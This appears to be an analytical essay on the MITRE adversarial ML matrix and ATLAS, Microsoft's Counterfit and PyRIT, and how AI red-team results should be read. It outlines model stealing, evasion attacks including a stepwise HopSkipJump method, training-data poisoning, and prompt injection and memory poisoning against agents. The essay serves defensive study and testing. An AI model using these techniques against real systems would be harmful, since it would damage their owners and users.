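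In the matrix, this is a single white technique, the use of a valid account. The *Case Studies Page* notes that someone with access to the training data could have made the model misclassify faces, but Hussein did not do this. MITRE and Microsoft included the case to show that protecting machine learning depends on ordinary measures such as limited permissions and multi-factor authentication. Anderson drew the same lesson from the Azure exercise.

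### How real were the "real attacks"?

Microsoft's announcement described the matrix as "grounded in real attacks". A later version of the *Case Studies Page* has eleven cases.

| Case | Who carried it out | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Security researcher | Registered an account and reached private code and data |
| GPT-2 | Machine learning researchers | Rebuilt the model from public documentation |
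| Proofpoint | Security researchers | Copied the email filter, then evaded it |
| Translation services | University researchers | Copied the models, then made two services mistranslate |
| Cylance malware detector | Security researchers | Added features of harmless files to malware |
| Azure service | Microsoft red team | Disrupted the service with adversarial examples |
| Edge AI product | Microsoft red team | Altered an image so that the model misread it |
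| Face identification service | MITRE red team | Used a specially designed patch to cause a chosen misidentification |
| Tay | Twitter users | Taught the chatbot offensive language |
| VirusTotal | Unknown person | Uploaded altered ransomware, most of which would not run, so that detectors learned from it |
| Face recognition by phone | Impostors | Turned photographs into video and fed it to the system in place of the camera |

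Researchers or red teams carried out eight of these cases, and people with apparently hostile aims carried out three. The VirusTotal uploader's motive is a guess. In Anderson's terms, eight cases demonstrate a risk and three a threat. The September draft described only six cases, and only the Tay case was hostile, so the evidence had improved by the later page.

The attackers in the three hostile cases also needed little machine learning expertise. Twitter users coordinated their messages, the VirusTotal uploader ran an existing program that rewrites code, and the impostors bought cheap phones and a virtual camera app. These cases are consistent with the later argument by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues that real attackers rarely use gradients.

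Whether "grounded in real attacks" is fair depends on whether "real" means effective against production systems or used by criminals. Microsoft said that it and MITRE had vetted the techniques as effective against production systems, and most of the cases support that claim. Some cases also fit badly with the project's request for attacks on commercial production systems. The people who rebuilt GPT-2 did not touch OpenAI's systems, and the Azure service was internal. The page gives no public source for four cases, including both Microsoft exercises.

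MITRE's leaders were more restrained. In a 2020 interview on the MITRE website, chief futurist Charles Clancy called the risks of AI "often overstated" and said the most dangerous adversaries of the electric grid are squirrels. Rodriguez argued in the same interview that testers must work with real threats, because anyone who tries to imagine every possible weakness will "never get anywhere".

The project page also misstated Gartner's 2019 forecast about poisoning, model theft and adversarial samples. Gartner forecast that these would account for 30% of "AI cyberattacks", but the page gave the figure as 30% of all cyberattacks. If 10 in 10,000 attacks involved AI, Gartner's version would mean three such attacks and the page's would mean 3,000. The September draft already contained the mistake, although Microsoft's announcement the following month quoted Gartner correctly.

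### From the matrix to ATLAS

MITRE says that McAfee, Palo Alto Networks, Citadel AI and others joined the project in spring 2021 for its second version, called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). The website opened that June. ATLAS then had 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies, with 14 of the tactics imported from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) release notes.

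MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), version 2026.07 of the catalogue's data, again has 16 tactics, after an earlier drop to 12. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access, which ranges from full knowledge of a model to control over what its sensors see, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model or crafting adversarial inputs. The second and third stages of the Proofpoint attack belong under staging. MITRE notes that such preparations are hard to stop because attackers can do some of them offline.

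The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques (more specific forms of a technique) and 33 case studies in September 2025. MITRE's data for May 2026 lists 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, counts 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

Much of the new material concerns AI agents. In September 2025, MITRE added techniques developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. An attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory or in a single conversation, find out which tools it has and what activates them, or make it send data out through one of those tools. The following month, MITRE added lateral movement, a tactic in which an attacker moves from one part of a victim's AI environment to another. MITRE notes that agents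 are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary users.

Some of this growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, took part in the phase that ended in spring 2026. The center credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also helped produce a first rapid report on an emerging AI incident and instructions for rehearsing attacks, beginning with prompt injection (hiding instructions in what a model reads) against company chatbots. ATLAS now has monthly releases.

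Attacks that use AI against ordinary networks mostly belong in ATT&CK. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to it. The same release added techniques that focus on AI, so ATT&CK now overlaps with ATLAS.

### Ratings for the evidence

Since September 2025, the data has included a maturity rating for techniques, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has added to the website as a filter. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

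This largely answers the objection to "grounded in real attacks", because readers can now distinguish what researchers have shown from what attackers have done. By these definitions, the Proofpoint attack alone would support a rating of "demonstrated", and the phone impostors would support "realized".

One documented use is enough for a technique to be rated "realized", even if the technique is ordinary, so the ratings don't measure how common or dangerous techniques are. In version 2026.07, acquiring public AI files, such as models and datasets, is "realized", while searching journals and conference proceedings is only "feasible", even though attackers can read papers. A low rating may therefore mean only that nobody has recorded an attacker using the technique, which is a serious limitation where logging is poor.

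### Independent tests of coverage

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, compared ATLAS, which then had 15 cases, with the AI Incident Database and the research literature. They report 89 attack scenarios, though the three groups they list add up to 88. Preparing the attack on the model was the most frequent tactic, with 30 occurrences. They also found threats that ATLAS had not documented, but some are doubtful as attacks on machine learning, such as the 2016 theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by code on a blockchain. They also classify the Clearview case as adversarial, although the case's own record rules that out.

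Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, repeated the exercise with 93 threats and used a language model to extract attack methods from more than 300 articles. They list model stealing against commercial language models among the threats missing from ATLAS. But model stealing was in the matrix from the beginning, so probably only this application of it was missing. Two of the four researchers also wrote the 2022 study, so this one is more a continuation than an independent check.

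*Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists five attacks absent from ATLAS. They include prompt stealing, malicious fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour) and Rowhammer, which corrupts one part of a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds that ATLAS is weak in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine text with other media, and multi-agent systems. It also criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, the opposite of the complaint that too few of its cases were real. Cisco, where Anderson now works, was presenting its own framework and so had an interest in finding gaps. The report also says that ATLAS prescribes no controls, though the catalogue already listed 26 mitigations by September 2025.

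All four works examine what ATLAS contains, but none tests whether analysts who use it detect more attacks or respond better. Practitioners discussed the original matrix at an RSA Conference session, *ATT&CK® for Adversarial Machine Learning: Tacky or Tasty?*, but the organisers allowed no recording and no attribution of comments.

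## Counterfit and the automated security testing of models

The matrix and ATLAS list attacks, but somebody still has to try them on each model a company runs. When Will Pearce joined Microsoft, around autumn 2020, this meant writing a separate script for each attack. In Microsoft's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, a podcast episode from June 2021, he said this did not scale. Existing libraries handled only one or two kinds of data, while he had to test models that worked with text, images, audio and arrays of numbers. His own attack on Proofpoint's email filter had needed about 15 files of code and several services, and he admitted it wasn't necessarily repeatable.

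Another Microsoft exercise shows that repeatedly altering and resubmitting inputs was the part of the work that most needed automating. According to the *Case Studies Page*, the Azure red team tested a new product for running AI "at the edge", on devices close to where the data arises. MITRE's record says the team obtained the publicly available model the product relied on, sent it queries and analysed the answers. An automated system then kept altering a picture, in ways a person could not see, until the model misread it. The altered picture also fooled the product. Doing this thousands of times by hand would be tedious, and the process is much the same for every model, apart from the code that submits the input and reads the answer.

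Pearce built Counterfit to run such loops for his own work. The name is a pun on "fitting" a model, which means training it on data, so to counterfit a model is to steal it. He and Siva Kumar wrote the announcement when Microsoft released the tool on 3 May 2021. Anderson led the team, which he told Security Unlocked included both the red team and a defensive side. He also helped present the tool, and Mackie reported in *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* that he and Ann Johnson, a Microsoft vice president, would discuss it in a webinar on 10 May.

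### Targets, attacks and frameworks

Counterfit connects a target to an attack. The target is a short piece of code that sends an input to a model and returns the model's answer. The attack is an algorithm that chooses the next input. Counterfit takes its attacks from existing libraries, called frameworks. The first two were the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a general collection, and TextAttack, which alters text.

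This separation saves work. A tester with 20 models and 15 attacks would otherwise need 300 scripts, one for each pair. With Counterfit, the tester writes 20 targets, and each can use any attack that suits its type of data.

The tester doesn't need to know how a model works inside, or whether it runs in a cloud, on a company's own servers or on a device. Microsoft modelled Counterfit's commands on Metasploit, a popular tool for attacking ordinary computer systems, so security staff would find them familiar. Pearce said that security people avoided conversations about machine learning because they assumed it meant mathematics. With Counterfit they could put their data in the right format and "let the math take care of itself".

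Microsoft expanded the tool considerably in December 2021.

| | May 2021 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Evasion | Evasion, model inversion, inference and model extraction |
| Attacker's access | Queries only | Queries only, or the inside of the model |
| Inputs | Tables, images, text | Also HTML pages and Windows programs |
| Frameworks | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, TextAttack | Also AugLy |

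The May announcement said that testers could use Counterfit to steal models as well as evade them. But the December announcement describes the first release as offering evasion attacks, so early users who wanted to steal a model probably had to supply the attack themselves.

AugLy makes ordinary edits to pictures, so including it in Counterfit added common corruption, which the 2019 taxonomy classed as an unintentional failure, to a tool for simulating attackers. The main page of Microsoft's Counterfit project lists 50 attacks on image models, 31 of which are edits such as blurring, cropping or adding an emoji. None of the listed attacks poisons training data, although poisoning most worried the organisations in the 2020 survey. Counterfit tests models that are already trained, so it cannot show whether an attacker could have corrupted the training data.

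### A search that sees only labels

Counterfit comes with several practice models, including one that reads handwritten digits from pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. To the model, each picture x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and f(x) is the digit it reports. An evasion attack on this model looks for a new picture x′ that solves the following problem:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), with at most Q queries.

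The size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The limit on queries matters because a real service may charge for each query or detect an unusual number of them.

An attacker can first steal a copy of the model and search on that, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022) points out that an attacker can also skip this step and query the target directly. One method for doing so, HopSkipJump, needs only the model's final label, without any confidence scores. In outline, it works like this:

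1. **Find a starting point.** Try random pictures until the model gives one of them a label other than the original digit.
2. **Approach the boundary.** Blend this picture with the original. If the model still misreads the halfway blend, move closer to the original; otherwise move back. From a starting distance of 16, ten queries locate a point where the label changes to within 16/2¹⁰, or about 0.016.
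3. **Choose a direction.** Make many small random changes u₁, u₂, …, uₙ at that point. Score each one sᵢ = +1 if the label is still wrong and sᵢ = −1 if it is right again. The average of sᵢuᵢ points roughly towards the pictures that the model misreads.
4. **Move and repeat.** Take a step in that direction, then blend back towards the original, usually ending closer to it than before.

The third step estimates a gradient without access to the model's internals, but it takes many queries. Counterfit's early default settings allowed 50 rounds, each using 100 to 1,000 queries to estimate a direction, so a full run could send 5,000 to 50,000 queries about one picture. Most contestants in the 2021 phishing competition needed fewer than ten queries for each success. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it supports Anderson's view that attackers will keep guessing as long as guessing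 works.

### What a success rate measures

Suppose that a team scans five digits, allows 5,000 queries for each, and counts a scan as successful if it changes the label with a change no larger than 2. These results are invented:

| Original digit | New label | Size of change | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 9 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0 | 6 | 2.7 | No, the change is too large |
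| 1 | None found | – | No |

The attack success rate is 3/5, or 60%. It would be 80% if the team accepted changes of any size, or if a longer search found a successful change to the 0 of size 1.8. The model is the same in all three cases, so a success rate means little unless the tester also reports the size limit, the number of queries and the attack.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the failed scan of the 1 shows only that this attack, from this starting point and with this many queries, did not find one. With 256 possible shades of grey for each of the 784 pixels, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, a number with almost 1,900 digits, and the search tried 5,000 of them.

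A sample run that Microsoft published with version 1.1.0 shows that a failed attack can reveal little about a model's security. HopSkipJump tried random pictures on the practice model for satellite images, found none that the model mislabelled, and stopped before the real search had begun. A model that gave every noisy picture the same label would produce this result, even if a tiny change to a real photograph could fool it. Counterfit then displayed "success: Attack completed" because the program had finished without crashing. The project's automated test for this model also waited for the word "success", which is enough to check the software but doesn't measure the model's security.

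### The Husky AI trial

Soon after the release, a security blogger tried Counterfit on Husky AI, an image classifier that decides whether a picture shows a husky, and described the work in Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*. The blogger wrote a target with two required functions, one to load the model and 1,316 sample pictures and another to return the model's scores. The goal was to alter a picture of a plush rabbit so that the model would classify it as a husky.

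Before the attack, the model gave the rabbit a score of 0.02 for husky and 0.98 for not husky. The author ran HopSkipJump with its default settings and found it easy and fast. But the attack altered the picture heavily, and the author thought other settings would probably give a better result. Some of the other attacks crashed.

The trial shows that an outsider could connect a new model and produce an adversarial example without writing an attack. The trial is weak evidence about real systems, because the author tested only one picture and loaded the model from a file instead of using the web service an attacker would face. The post shows the altered picture but gives no score for it.

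### Objections to the tool

When an interviewer asked Pearce how Counterfit helped prevent model stealing, he laughed and answered, "it doesn't". He compared it to a vulnerability scanner, which security teams run every month to see whether their repairs have worked. Counterfit also records every input and output, which a company could use to develop ways to detect attacks. Tori Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's AI red team operations, described a similar division of labour in Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation* in 2025. She called the team an "indicator light" and others, such as the product's developers, the mechanics.

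The comparison with a scanner assumes that developers can fix the flaws it finds, but Anderson had raised the difficulty of patching AI systems. A scanner also needs a list of things to scan, but Pearce noted that organisations did not keep inventories of their models.

The interviewer also asked how Microsoft would stop criminals from using Counterfit. Pearce said he had no "good answer". He expected adversaries to attack models anyway and argued that "offense drives defense". If organisations noticed more attacks, he reasoned, they would protect themselves, and if they noticed none, attackers were evidently not interested. The second half of this argument is weak because Pearce said many machine learning systems lack security logs, so their owners could miss an increase in attacks. A better defence of the release is that Counterfit's algorithms were already public, so criminals gained convenience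 more than new methods. Pearce also conceded that he and his colleagues "might've missed the mark completely" about whether attackers would choose to attack models.

Matilda Rhode, a researcher at Airbus, raised a more technical problem in a comment included in Microsoft's announcement. She welcomed the tool but wanted to know where attacks in "feature space", the list of numbers that a model receives, can be carried out in "problem space", the world of real files, objects and events. Counterfit's practice model for credit card fraud takes 30 numbers per transaction. An algorithm can adjust them freely until the model approves the transaction, but there may be no purchase that would produce those numbers. Malware has a similar constraint, because it must still run after it has been disguised.

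Pearce's most practical example avoids this problem. His team changed a digit on a receipt so that a $20 expense became $30. Anyone can make that change to a real receipt, and the gain is obvious. But many expense systems send a claim to a person if the model's confidence is below, say, 90%, so a fraudster needs the model to misread the receipt with high confidence. Such examples also helped Pearce persuade product teams, who were less impressed when he made a model mistake a dog for a cat.

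### The risk assessment framework

Microsoft released a risk assessment framework for AI systems in the same December 2021 announcement as the Counterfit update. The framework covers the whole life of a system, from collecting and processing data to deploying the model, along with suppliers, backups and recovery plans. For each stage it lists threats and recommended practices. An organisation can compare these practices with its own, identify gaps and track its progress.

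When Microsoft added more academic attacks to Counterfit, it warned that relying too heavily on academic adversarial machine learning to secure models "oversimplifies the problem in practice". The warning was sensible, and the Azure exercise shows why a company needs broader security testing as well as these attacks. Counterfit could have automated the search for adversarial examples, but no test of the model's answers would have revealed that an ordinary account gave access to the model file.

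Boston Consulting Group said it already followed practices in the framework. Microsoft gave no evidence that organisations using the framework suffered fewer attacks. It said Counterfit had been "heavily downloaded" but gave no number.

### Arsenal and the end of Counterfit's development

MITRE (2023) later worked with Microsoft to develop Arsenal, a plug-in for CALDERA, a MITRE platform that imitates the behaviour of particular attackers. Arsenal lets CALDERA use Counterfit's library to carry out techniques from ATLAS, so a tester can rehearse an attack on a model as part of an attack on a company's network, much as the red team had done by hand on Azure. At its release in March 2023, after Anderson had left Microsoft, the plug-in had only a limited number of attacker profiles.

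Counterfit has apparently been dormant since 4 October 2023, the date of the last repository change recorded by Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. When the service last checked, in March 2025, 24 issues were open. Microsoft hasn't stated on the project page that it has retired the tool, and the page still lists full support for Windows and macOS as a work in progress.

### Why generative models needed another tool

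Microsoft (2024) wrote in February that Counterfit was still useful for traditional models but did not meet the company's needs for generative AI. For that purpose, Microsoft replaced it with PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. Like Counterfit, PyRIT began as a set of one-off scripts, which the red team started writing in 2022. Gary Lopez created the project. The long list of contributors includes Siva Kumar but not Anderson or Pearce.

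Microsoft gave three reasons for starting again. Testers of generative AI have to look for harmful content and unfairness as well as security failures. The products also vary widely, from standalone chatbots to features inside existing software, and they may handle text, sound, pictures or video. Finally, the same input can produce a different answer each time.

The last of these means that testing a prompt once is not enough. Suppose a malicious prompt works on 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it once will probably see a refusal and conclude that the system is safe. An attacker who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one success.

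Success is also harder to recognise. A digit classifier has only ten possible labels, so a program can easily check whether the label has changed, but a chatbot can give a harmful answer in countless ways. PyRIT sends a prompt and scores the answer using either a conventional classifier or another language model. In its more elaborate mode, it uses the score to write the next prompt. This is the same kind of loop as in the Edge AI exercise, but with a language model generating the changes. The results are only as reliable as the scorer, which may pass a harmful answer or flag a harmless one.

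Automation can make testing much faster. In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft's testers generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft still recommends manual testing to find blind spots, and uses PyRIT to show testers where to look more closely.

Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a public preview of the agent, which builds PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for developing AI applications. According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the service attacks a model or application automatically, calculates the attack success rate and produces a scorecard. Developers can therefore run a basic test without a red team.

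These scores need to be read as carefully as the invented ones for the digit classifier. Microsoft published a trial of one application with three models from 2024. The attack success rate was 0% with GPT-4o mini, 2% with Llama 3.1 and 12.5% with Hermes 3. But GPT-4o mini ran on Azure behind a content filter that blocked many of the attacks, while the other two ran through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The 0% is therefore a result for the model and the filter together, although the tester expected the model to do as well without the filter.

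In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended the service to AI agents. Agents are harder to test because the damage may come from what they do with their tools rather than what they write. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT has no built-in model of an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. A tester can write prompts that simulate an agent with limited permissions, but an agent that behaves well in such a test may still run in a system that doesn't enforce those limits.
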